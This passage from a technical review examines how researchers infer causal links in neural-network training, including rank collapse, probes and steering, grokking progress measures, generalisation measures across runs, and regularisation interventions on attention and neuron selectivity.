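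A network counted as having acquired a task at the first step where its accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three consecutive checkpoints. By this rule, the networks acquired 142 of the 144 combinations. In every network, effective rank fell sharply early in training and then recovered. For modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division), the rank fell to about 2 at every model size.

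For the three hard tasks, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the collapse reached its lowest point before the model acquired the task. At the middle level of difficulty, this held in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed. Larger networks often acquired the five easy tasks during the collapse, so there was no detectable gap between the two events. Billa concludes that effective rank is an early sign of an ability if the task is hard for the model.

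The rule has a few exceptions when all three levels are counted. At two model sizes, the collapse came first in eight of the nine hard combinations (89%). The exception is probably single-digit multiplication, which those two networks learned by steps 900 and 500.

### Any early event would have passed

The collapse happened between steps 200 and 1,000 for every task. At the middle level, no network learned a hard task before step 2,600, so the collapse would have come first even if it had nothing to do with learning arithmetic.

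Other early events pass the same test. In these runs, the size of the weight updates increased gradually until step 1,000, and this warm-up ended before every hard task at the middle level. Every network learned to copy five digits even earlier, by step 700. The lack of a gap for easy tasks doesn't help distinguish the explanations, since a task that a network learns between steps 200 and 1,000 will overlap with any event in that period.

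If the collapse determined when a network acquires a task, the two times should vary together. But the collapse came at nearly the same time for all tasks, while acquisition ranged from step 100 to step 56,000. Billa also tested whether the depth of the collapse predicted which tasks a network would acquire first. Depth separated hard tasks from easy ones, but within either group it predicted the order no better than chance.

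The smallest network's representations collapsed on every task, including multiplication, but the network never reached 50% accuracy on two-digit multiplication. A collapse is therefore not enough for an ability to follow. The study also has no case without a collapse, so it can't show whether a collapse is necessary.

Billa found a much longer gap in Pythia-2.8B. On a logical deduction task, effective rank reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa puts the gap at about 49,000 steps and treats it as confirmation. But rank also collapsed within the first few hundred steps on benchmarks that were easy for the model, so the length of the gap mostly reflects how late the model learned the task.

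Billa also intervened by freezing one layer of the smallest network for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. An unfrozen network of the same size had acquired this task at step 7,500 in the main experiment, so differences of this size can arise without freezing. Billa rightly concludes that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence.

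### The order depends on the output measure

Accuracy is a strict measure when answers have several digits, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If a network gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it gets only one in eight three-digit answers right. The log-probability of the correct answer reflects this partial progress. In Billa's networks, the log-probability passed the midpoint between its starting and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%.

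This can reverse the order of events. The table shows how often the collapse came before the acquisition of hard tasks under different definitions. In the middle columns, a task counts as acquired once the log-probability has completed a given fraction of its total rise.

| Weights in the network | 25% of the rise | 50% | 75% | 90% | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
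| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |

Billa prefers accuracy because a network at the log-probability midpoint typically gets only 0 to 15% of answers right and can't yet do the task. Accuracy is a reasonable choice for judging when a network becomes useful, but less so for judging what started the learning, since a collapse that comes after the first progress can't have started it.

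Some of the early progress has nothing to do with arithmetic, though. The networks choose among 41 characters, so guessing at random gives the correct one a log-probability of -ln 41, or -3.7. A network that has learned only to answer with a digit, and guesses among the ten, raises this to -ln 10, or -2.3. If the final value is near zero, that is 38% of the total rise. The 25% column may therefore show only that the networks learned the format of the answers before the collapse. To settle which quantity changed first, researchers would need a measure of partial progress on the arithmetic itself, such as the log-probability of the correct digit compared with the other nine.

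### When information is readable but has no effect

Billa also trained probes to read the correct answer from the network's internal activity, and reports that they succeeded before the network did. Just before the smallest network acquired two-digit addition, the probe got 75% of characters right, while the network got 43% of whole answers right. A network that got each of three digits right 75% of the time would get 42% of answers right if its errors were independent, so these figures don't show that Billa's network had any hidden ability.

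In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether, once a probe can read information from a network, changing that information alters the output. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, with four kinds of task. For each of these 192 combinations, Xun trained a probe to read a target variable, then pushed the network's activity in the direction that the probe used. Xun measured the effect on the difference between the correct answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

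Almost any push will change the output slightly, so Xun compared each effect e with the effects of random pushes of the same size at the same place in the network:

$$z = \frac{e - \text{mean effect of random pushes}}{\text{standard deviation of those effects}}$$

This is a good null comparison, because it tests whether the probe's direction matters more than an arbitrary one.

Probes could read the information inside the models long before the models used it well. From the first checkpoint, the probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 99% of the time in every model. The models' own answer scores improved much later. In the largest model, they ranked the positive example higher 52% of the time at step 1,000, close to guessing, and 91% of the time at the end.

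The pushes had almost no effect. Averaged over tasks, z was between -2 and 2 in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all in the first 2,000 steps, the push made the correct answer less likely. The one helpful push was in the largest model at step 8,000, and its effect was gone by step 16,000. If no push had any real effect and the 48 results were independent, about two would fall outside the range by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. The cluster of early harmful pushes is harder to explain by chance.

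The paper's subtitle is "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal", but neither change is visible in the data. The probes had already reached their ceiling at the first checkpoint, and a test on the untrained network would have shown how much of their success came from training. At the last checkpoint, pushing had no detectable effect in any of the six models. Xun also reports that readability came first in 11 out of 11 cases, but by definition a case counts only if its milestones occur in the expected order.

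The models may still use the information despite this null result. A probe finds a direction that predicts the variable, but later layers may read the variable from another direction. The pushes were also weak. The largest effect on the score was 0.016, which changes the odds between two answers by less than 2%. However, Xun found that stronger pushes within the tested range made no difference.

Xun preregistered two hypotheses about when control over the output would emerge, and reports that both tests were inconclusive. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave a weak result in the same direction.

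Xun also checked whether the files for different checkpoints differed, and a public copy of Pythia-2.8B failed this check. A separate report found that its files were identical from step 0 to step 6,300. Anyone who used them to study the order of changes would date every change within that range to after step 6,300.

### Progress measures for grokking

Timing is more informative when researchers already know the mechanism. In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The model soon fitted those pairs perfectly, but it answered new ones correctly only after about 10,000 epochs.

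By examining the finished network, they worked out how it adds. It treats numbers as angles, and its score for a possible answer c to a + b is roughly a weighted sum of terms

$$\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Every term is largest when c is the right answer. The network relied on five values of k, called the key frequencies. Removing any of them raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

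Nanda and colleagues then went back and computed two measures over the course of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
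| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network came to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had memorised, yet its loss on new pairs stayed flat. The general solution was therefore forming before the sudden improvement, which came as the network shed what it had memorised. These measurements are much better evidence than the early collapse in rank, because each one ablates a mechanism that the researchers had tested in the finished network.

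However, researchers can use these measures only after training, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies matter. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen.

The local learning coefficient doesn't require knowing the mechanism. It describes how many nearby settings of the weights would do almost as well as the current ones. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

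$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where λ is the coefficient. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as ε does, so many settings work nearly equally well.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tracked λ in 100 runs of a small two-layer network that learned addition modulo 53. The estimates of λ used only training examples, but they closely followed the loss on new examples. λ peaked before the network began to generalise, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose. A simpler measure of the loss's curvature peaked at about the same time.

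Although λ peaks early, Cullen and colleagues say only that it tracks the onset of generalisation, not that it predicts it. They did not test whether someone watching a run could recognise the peak before the transition or estimate how long after it the transition would come. Their curves are averages over 100 runs, so the peak may not come first in every run.

Billa cites this work as evidence that λ tracks transitions without predicting them, and found no distinct early event in λ in the smallest network. But λ peaked in that network at about step 400, before the network acquired any hard task. Billa counted the lowest point of effective rank as an event, and if the peak in λ were counted the same way, λ would also have preceded every hard task.

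## What do comparisons across separate training runs add?

With most of the methods so far, researchers look for a cause within the history of one run. They can also compare separate runs at the same step to see whether those with more of an internal quantity A also show more of an output B. Training time can't explain such a correlation, because all the runs have trained for equally long. But runs differ in their seeds, and often in size, architecture or training settings, and any of these can affect both A and B.

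The two kinds of comparison can give opposite answers. Suppose that in three runs, A and B both start at 0 and rise in a straight line.

| Run | Final A | Final B | Correlation within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | +1 |

Across the three final points, the correlation is -1. This could happen if A and B grow during training but compete for the network's limited capacity, so that a run with more of one ends up with less of the other. Pooling the three starting points and the three final points gives a correlation of +0.5, because the pooled covariance adds up both relationships:

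$$\underbrace{0.67}_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{0.83}_{\text{average within runs}} + \underbrace{(-0.17)}_{\text{between the runs' averages}}$$

Both variances are 1.33, so r is 0.67/1.33, or 0.5. This number answers neither question.

Training time can also confound comparisons across runs, because some runs learn faster than others. Suppose two unrelated quantities both follow 1 - exp(-5t), where t is the fraction of training completed, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05. A third of the runs learn 20% faster than normal and a third learn 20% slower. A fifth of the way through training, the two quantities correlate at about 0.6 across runs, because the fast runs are ahead on both. By the end, when the curves have flattened, the correlation is only 0.02. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing runs at the same loss instead of the same step, but controlling for loss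 can itself create a spurious correlation.

### Predicting which networks generalise

The most developed method for comparing runs comes from research on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new examples and on training examples. Theorists have proposed dozens of quantities that should be higher in networks with a larger gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 of them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019).

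The researchers trained 2,187 image classifiers, one for every combination of three values of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). The hyperparameters were batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay (a pull towards small weights) and training algorithm. Each network trained until its training loss reached 0.01. Had they instead trained for a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the gap between training and test performance.

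Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. τ is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. But a measure can score well on τ just by reflecting one influential hyperparameter. In these experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have reached 0.362.

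They therefore also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the result over all settings of the other six. The mean of these averages for the seven hyperparameters is Ψ:

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} \psi_i$$

The depth-only measure scores just 0.11 on Ψ. The table shows four real measures.

| Measure | ψ when dropout varies | ψ when learning rate varies | ψ when depth varies | τ over all networks | Ψ |
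|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Distance from starting weights | -0.833 | -0.718 | 0.526 | -0.263 | -0.341 |
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | -0.909 | -0.175 | -0.154 |

Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights, scaled to the weights' size, ruin the network's fit to its training data. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. The path norm's τ of 0.373 is barely higher than that of the measure based only on depth, but its Ψ shows that it does more than track depth. The distance from the starting weights is positively related to the gap when depth varies and strongly negatively related when dropout varies, so a researcher who varied only one of these would be misled.

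Even when only one hyperparameter changes, it may affect the measure and the gap by separate routes. Jiang and colleagues tried to detect this with conditional mutual information. For a pair of networks, they asked how much it helps to know which one has the higher measure when guessing which has the larger gap, if one already knows some of their hyperparameters:

$$\mathcal{K} = \min_{|S|\le 2} \frac{I(V_\mu;\,V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}$$

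V_μ and V_g are the signs of the differences in the measure and the gap, and U_S stands for the known hyperparameters. I is the information that one sign gives about the other, and H is the uncertainty about the gap. A score of 0 means the measure doesn't help predict the sign of the difference in the gap, and 1 means it fully determines that sign. The minimum covers every set of up to two hyperparameters. Sharpness scored 0.054, random numbers 0.0001, and the number of weights 0.00. For comparison, the true gap with added noise of standard deviation 0.05 scored 0.050.

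A follow-up paper, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020), pointed out that controlling for two hyperparameters leaves some confounding in place if three or more affect both quantities. But controlling for all seven would make the score zero for every measure, because only one network has each combination of settings. Training several seeds per combination would leave some variation to study.

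### A measure that works on average can fail completely

Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to averaging, since a good theory should not predict the wrong direction under some conditions. They trained networks from ten seeds in each of 1,000 settings, which varied in learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect and counted how often a measure and the gap moved in opposite directions. They excluded pairs whose difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise in the test set, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width.

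Each of the 24 measures failed completely for at least one pair of settings, meaning that it predicted the wrong direction for every usable pair of seeds. Most measures did well when only the size of the training set changed, but every measure had at least one complete failure when depth changed. The path norm made no errors for depth on one of the two datasets.

A measure can fail this demanding test and still have a causal effect because a change in depth, for example, can also affect the gap in the opposite direction through another mechanism. The failures do show that none of these measures can explain the gap alone.

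Success wouldn't establish a cause either, as Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate with a support vector machine. This simple classifier separates two classes with a boundary defined by a list of weights w. Training chooses the shortest w that satisfies

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$$

for every training example x_i, whose label y_i is 1 or -1. If the classes lie close together, w has to be long, and the classifier is also likely to make more errors on new examples. The length of w can therefore predict errors across datasets. But doubling w after training leaves every prediction unchanged, because only the sign of w · x matters. The spacing of the classes is a common cause of the long weights and the errors.

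Modern networks whose normalisation layers cancel out the scale of the weights have a similar property. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, prove that one can make the weights of such a network grow enormously while it computes the same function at every step. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will grow too, although the network's errors stay the same.

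Ordinary changes to training can have nearly as large an effect. Zhang and Louis found path norms near 0.1 in an image classifier trained with the Adam algorithm at a learning rate of 0.01. At a rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 100,000 and 1,000,000 for small training sets and fell ten-thousandfold as the training set grew. Test error was nearly the same at both rates. If a comparison included runs at both rates, differences in path norm would mostly reflect which rate each run had used.

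Zhang and Louis propose an instability score, which is how much a measure varies among runs with nearly the same test error, minus the variation that comes from random seeds alone. Path norms have high scores, while counts of weights score about zero. But a low score is not enough to recommend a measure, because the number of weights tended to rank networks in the wrong order in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

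### Architecture as a common cause

Networks of different depths often differ in almost everything else, so mixing them can hide or create a relationship. Martin and Mahoney found this in a public collection of trained networks (*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, 2021). Measures based on the scale of the weights predicted accuracy well overall but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. The pattern was reversed for measures based on the shape of a distribution derived from the weights, which did well at each depth but could do poorly overall.

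Conclusions from comparing training runs can depend heavily on how researchers control for architecture. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers with 18, 50 and 101 layers in 75 runs, measuring every five epochs how well the network's internal activity separated the classes. A change of more than 5% of the initial value in any of four parts of the network counted as a transition. Networks with more transitions tended to be less accurate.

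| Dataset | Runs | r between transitions and accuracy | Controlling for number of layers | Controlling for architecture as a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | -0.838 | -0.308 | +0.042 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | -0.874 | -0.687 | -0.259 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | -0.451 | +0.186 | -0.114 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 | -0.188 | +0.110 | -0.239 |

The paper bases its claim of an effect beyond depth on the partial correlation of -0.687 for CIFAR-100 (p = 0.007). This figure is calculated as if transitions and accuracy both changed linearly with the number of layers, but they don't. The average number of transitions was 0.8 with 18 layers and 7.8 with both 50 and 101. Average accuracy also changed most between 18 and 50 layers, falling from 56.6% to 49.1%, and was 46.2% with 101.

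Subtracting a straight line leaves this shared bend in the data. Fitting a line to each of two sets of three averages leaves residuals that always correlate at 1 or -1, unless either set is exactly straight. So the -0.687 may largely reflect how the 18-layer networks differ from the other two kinds.

Treating architecture as a categorical variable removes each architecture's average, leaving only differences between seeds. The CIFAR-100 correlation then drops to -0.259, with a 95% interval of roughly -0.71 to 0.34. Jithendrakumar acknowledges that this interval is too wide to confirm or rule out a link. The CIFAR-10 result comes from twice as many runs, and its interval of about -0.34 to 0.41 makes a strong link within architectures unlikely.

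Controlling for architecture is safer than controlling for loss, because architecture is fixed before training, so transitions can't affect accuracy by changing it. But controlling for architecture leaves little variation. With about ten measurements per run, the deeper networks were already close to the highest possible count, so their counts could hardly differ between seeds.

### Attention patterns in hundreds of small models

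With enough runs, researchers can study differences between runs of the same architecture. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. They trained 15 models for each of 18 hyperparameter combinations, pairing each of five sets of starting weights with each of three orders of the training data.

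A network could classify the training strings correctly by checking only that each had as many opening as closing parentheses, or by also checking that the parentheses were properly nested. Every network was at least 99% accurate on the kinds of strings seen in training. To see which rule each had learned, the researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but aren't properly nested.

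On familiar strings, some attention heads distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which never happens in a nested string. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

Hyperparameters explain much of this. One-layer networks never had these heads and never learned the nesting rule. To compare predictors, Li and colleagues calculated the probability that each would rank a randomly chosen network that learned the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that didn't. A predictor no better than chance would score 0.5.

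| Predictor | New runs with familiar settings | New runs with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Someone who knows how networks with the same settings usually turn out can predict a new network's outcome without examining its internals. For unfamiliar settings, the heads are a better predictor than the settings. The heads were also informative among runs with the same depth and weight decay whenever those runs had learned different rules.

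The heads don't necessarily produce the behaviour they predict. Li and colleagues made every head in the networks spread its attention evenly. Networks where one type of head was active on the new strings then followed the nesting rule less, as one would expect. Networks with another type followed it more, even though that type was also more common in networks that followed the rule.

A common cause could produce this pattern. Let R be how firmly a network has learned nesting, and suppose A = R and B = 2R - 0.5A. Across runs, B equals 1.5A and the correlation is 1, yet raising A while holding R fixed would lower B.

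The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their attention on the new strings. When they instead classify heads by their attention on familiar strings, as they did to make their predictions, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. So the study is good evidence that a pattern can correlate with a behaviour it suppresses, but weaker evidence that the patterns used for prediction suppressed the behaviour they correlated with.

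A second experiment rules out hyperparameters as an explanation, because its 79 language models differed essentially only in seed. The models learned to turn statements into questions, which they could do by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary were more likely to apply the main-verb rule to new kinds of sentence. Ranking the models by whether they had such a head was correct 76% of the time. But ablating these heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads seem to indicate which rule a model has learned without being necessary for applying it.

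### Training the same model twice

Researchers can control for many differences between models by training each one in two ways and comparing the changes. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, did this with 80 language models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. Such models are useful for testing whether interpretability tools can find a known rule. Wang and colleagues suspected that this earlier training had damaged the models' general abilities, and that the damage affected how well the tools worked.

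They retrained each model from the same base model with the same rule, but with a different training method. Suppose that a tool's success R on version v of model i depends on the model's general ability G and on fixed features of the model and its rule, α_i:

$$R_{iv} = \alpha_i + \beta\,G_{iv} + \delta_v + e_{iv}$$

Subtracting one version from the other gives

$$\Delta R_i = \beta\,\Delta G_i + \Delta\delta + \Delta e_i$$

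The fixed features cancel, so a model with an easy rule no longer distorts the result. The average effect of switching training methods is now the constant Δδ, which doesn't affect β.

Wang and colleagues tested nine tools, including the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. Changes in the models' scores on general tests explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved (p far below 0.001). The coefficients for general knowledge and chat quality were both 0.34, so the tool improved most in models that had regained the most ability.

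This is stronger evidence than a correlation across 80 unrelated models, but it doesn't show that general ability makes the logit lens work better. The new training method may have repaired some models' internal activity more than others', and those repairs could have improved test scores and logit lens results separately.

### How many seeds are enough?

Few researchers can train hundreds of large language models, so most depend on models that others release. Biderman and colleagues note that most studies of circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

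Ten seeds are enough to check whether a pattern recurs, but not to measure most correlations across runs. With ten independent runs, r must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation requires about 29 runs if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3.

Combining the runs from all five sizes would help if researchers first subtracted each size's average from both quantities. The cut-off for the 50 runs would then be about 0.29, assuming the relationship is the same at every size. Without the subtraction, differences in model size could easily produce the whole correlation.

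*PolyPythias* also reports that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This stability supports generalising from one run, but it makes correlations across runs harder to detect. If the true values of attention and accuracy each vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, even a perfect correlation between the true values will appear as about 0.14.

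Averaging over seeds also isn't always appropriate. Biderman and colleagues point out that it treats differences between runs as noise, when they may be part of what needs explaining. In the parentheses experiment, networks with the same settings sometimes learned different rules, so an average over them wouldn't describe any actual network.

Varying the random seed has a clear advantage, because the seed is unrelated to the researcher's choice of architecture or hyperparameters. But changing the seed usually changes all the starting weights and the order of the training data at once, so whatever raised A in some runs may also have raised B without acting through A.

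## How do interventions separate quantities that change together?

An experimenter who directly changes an internal quantity knows why it changed, but still has to check what else the change affected. Researchers intervene on networks in three main ways, and each tests a different causal claim.

| Intervention | Claim it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component at a checkpoint | The network relies on the component at that moment | Other components may do the same job, or the removal may disrupt parts that never used the component |
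| Suppressing or promoting a quantity during training | The quantity affects what the network goes on to learn | The pressure may harm learning in general, or the network may develop the quantity in a form that the measure misses |
| Retraining with a changed architecture | Networks can't learn the behaviour without the quantity | The new network may reach the same behaviour by another route, and the change may affect much else |

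### What each intervention can and can't show

Ablation is the quickest of the three because it requires no training. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that it only measures the effect of removing a neuron from a network that developed with it. Redundancy can also make a useful component look unimportant, which may have happened with the heads for ambiguous words in Pythia.

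Removing a component can also make it look useful when it isn't. Suppose one component adds 5 to a later layer's input, another subtracts 5, and neither has any function. Their effects cancel, but removing the first leaves the second unopposed, and performance falls. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a structure that mattered only early in training could survive this way.

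One control for such damage is to compare the intervention's effects with those of a random change of the same size. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) does this for edits to a language model's internal representations. It also reports that later layers can weaken an edit, so a small downstream effect may partly reflect compensation within the network.

To test whether a quantity matters for learning, researchers often add a term to the loss:

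$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda Q$$

Training suppresses the quantity Q when λ is positive and promotes it when λ is negative. The extra term, called a regulariser, acts on every weight that influences Q, including weights that serve other purposes. Other training-time interventions have the same weakness. When Yuchen Li and colleagues made the gradients of different examples more alike, their models also fitted the training examples less well.

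Retraining with a changed architecture gives the network the most freedom to adapt. If the behaviour still appears without the quantity, the quantity is not necessary for the behaviour. But networks with the original architecture may still depend on the quantity.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT, an early language model, learned by filling in masked words in a text. Some of its attention heads specialise in a particular grammatical relation. In "The cook tasted the hot soup", one head might link "tasted" to its object, "soup", while another links "soup" to "hot". Chen and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure. They measure it by how accurately one can recover a sentence's grammatical links from the heads' attention.

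The earlier evidence conflicted. Other researchers had found that removing the specialised heads from a trained model did more damage than removing other heads. But across 25 separately trained BERT models, the structure did not correlate significantly with loss or grammatical ability. Saphra, who also worked on the 2023 study, suggests in the essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that random seeds may not vary the structure enough to affect behaviour.

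Chen and colleagues then followed three new runs through training. At around step 20,000, the structure appeared abruptly and the loss dropped steeply. Immediately afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. This order is consistent with the structure enabling grammatical ability, but a common cause that affected the structure first and grammatical ability later would produce the same order.

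The researchers intervened with a regulariser in which Q adds up the highest attention weight between the two words in each grammatically linked pair. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
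| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppression prevented the jump in grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but that claim is too strong for BLiMP as a whole. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, and the suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over guessing. The 0.07 difference between the two groups' scores is only about two standard errors. Chen and colleagues add that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

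The penalty could also have harmed grammar by discouraging attention to words that are often both nearby and informative, whether or not any head specialises in a grammatical relation. An equal penalty on attention to unrelated words at the same distances would help separate these explanations.

The promotion experiment provides some of the missing evidence. According to Saphra's essay, promoting the structure made both it and grammatical ability appear earlier, which general damage from the regulariser would not explain. But promotion also made the loss fall faster early on, so it may have sped up learning more broadly. By step 100,000, it had not improved BLiMP scores and had made the loss and GLUE scores much worse. Increasing a useful quantity does not always help, perhaps because the structure competes with other ways of predicting words.

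The effect of suppression depended heavily on its timing. When the researchers suppressed the structure for only 3,000 steps, the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower than without intervention, although this advantage stopped being significant with longer training. Much longer suppression kept the structure from ever appearing abruptly. The models were worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during another phase change, which began around step 6,000 in the suppressed runs. Switching a regulariser on or off can therefore harm a model by itself, and an experiment with a single switching time could easily attribute that harm to the suppressed quantity.

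### Neurons that prefer one class of image

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether image classifiers need neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron's index is the difference between its average activity for its favourite class and its average activity for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The researchers added a term for the average index to the loss, trained 20 networks at each strength of that term and compared their accuracy.

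Reducing selectivity often improved test accuracy. In one network, cutting average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network the researchers tested.

A network could satisfy this regulariser without losing selectivity. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 3 for dogs and 1 for cats, and another has 1 for dogs and 3 for cats. Rotating these responses could spread the same distinction over combinations of neurons, and the selectivity index for single neurons would miss much of it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. Selectivity in these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so it had not merely shifted from single neurons to combinations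 of them.

These results don't explain why networks develop selective neurons. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found part of the answer by tracking when they appear. In the early and middle layers of a larger image classifier, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage during those early epochs than later, while ablating random neurons did about the same damage throughout. But in these layers, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones at every epoch, so the selective neurons were not the most important even early in training.

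The regulariser gave a clearer contrast. Networks penalised from the start never reached normal accuracy while the penalty lasted, but networks penalised equally strongly from epoch 1 or later did almost as well as those without a penalty. Ablating selective neurons only in the finished network would not have revealed this effect of timing.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training, but the strength of their penalty makes this less certain. A network that guesses among the 1,000 classes in their data has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. At the penalty's strength of 20, an average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to that, so the first updates may have gone toward reducing the penalty almost as much as toward learning the task. At a strength of 1, penalising from the start made little difference. Penalising selectivity late in training did no harm,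 but an untrained network may be more vulnerable to any strong penalty. An equally strong penalty on something irrelevant, applied from the start, would test this.

### Three changes near step 1,000

BERT and these image classifiers are now old and small, but more recent work has applied all three kinds of intervention to a group of quantities in modern language models.

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that list. In most large language models, a few of these numbers become hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, mostly at the first token of the text. Researchers call them massive activations. Many attention heads also give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is, and a token that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink. One explanation is that a head's attention shares must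 add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to has to put its attention somewhere. In the middle layers, a text's token representations also become compressed, meaning that most of their total strength lies along one direction.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pythia, all three appear together at around step 1,000 and stay together for the rest of training. That alone is weak evidence of a connection, because the heads for ambiguous words also changed at around step 1,000 in the smallest Pythia model.

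The three quantities also change together from layer to layer. Across several finished models, changes in the size of the first token's representation correlated at -0.9 with changes in entropy, which is low when representations are compressed. The size of the first token's representation correlated at 0.58 with attention sinks.

### Compression follows from the arithmetic

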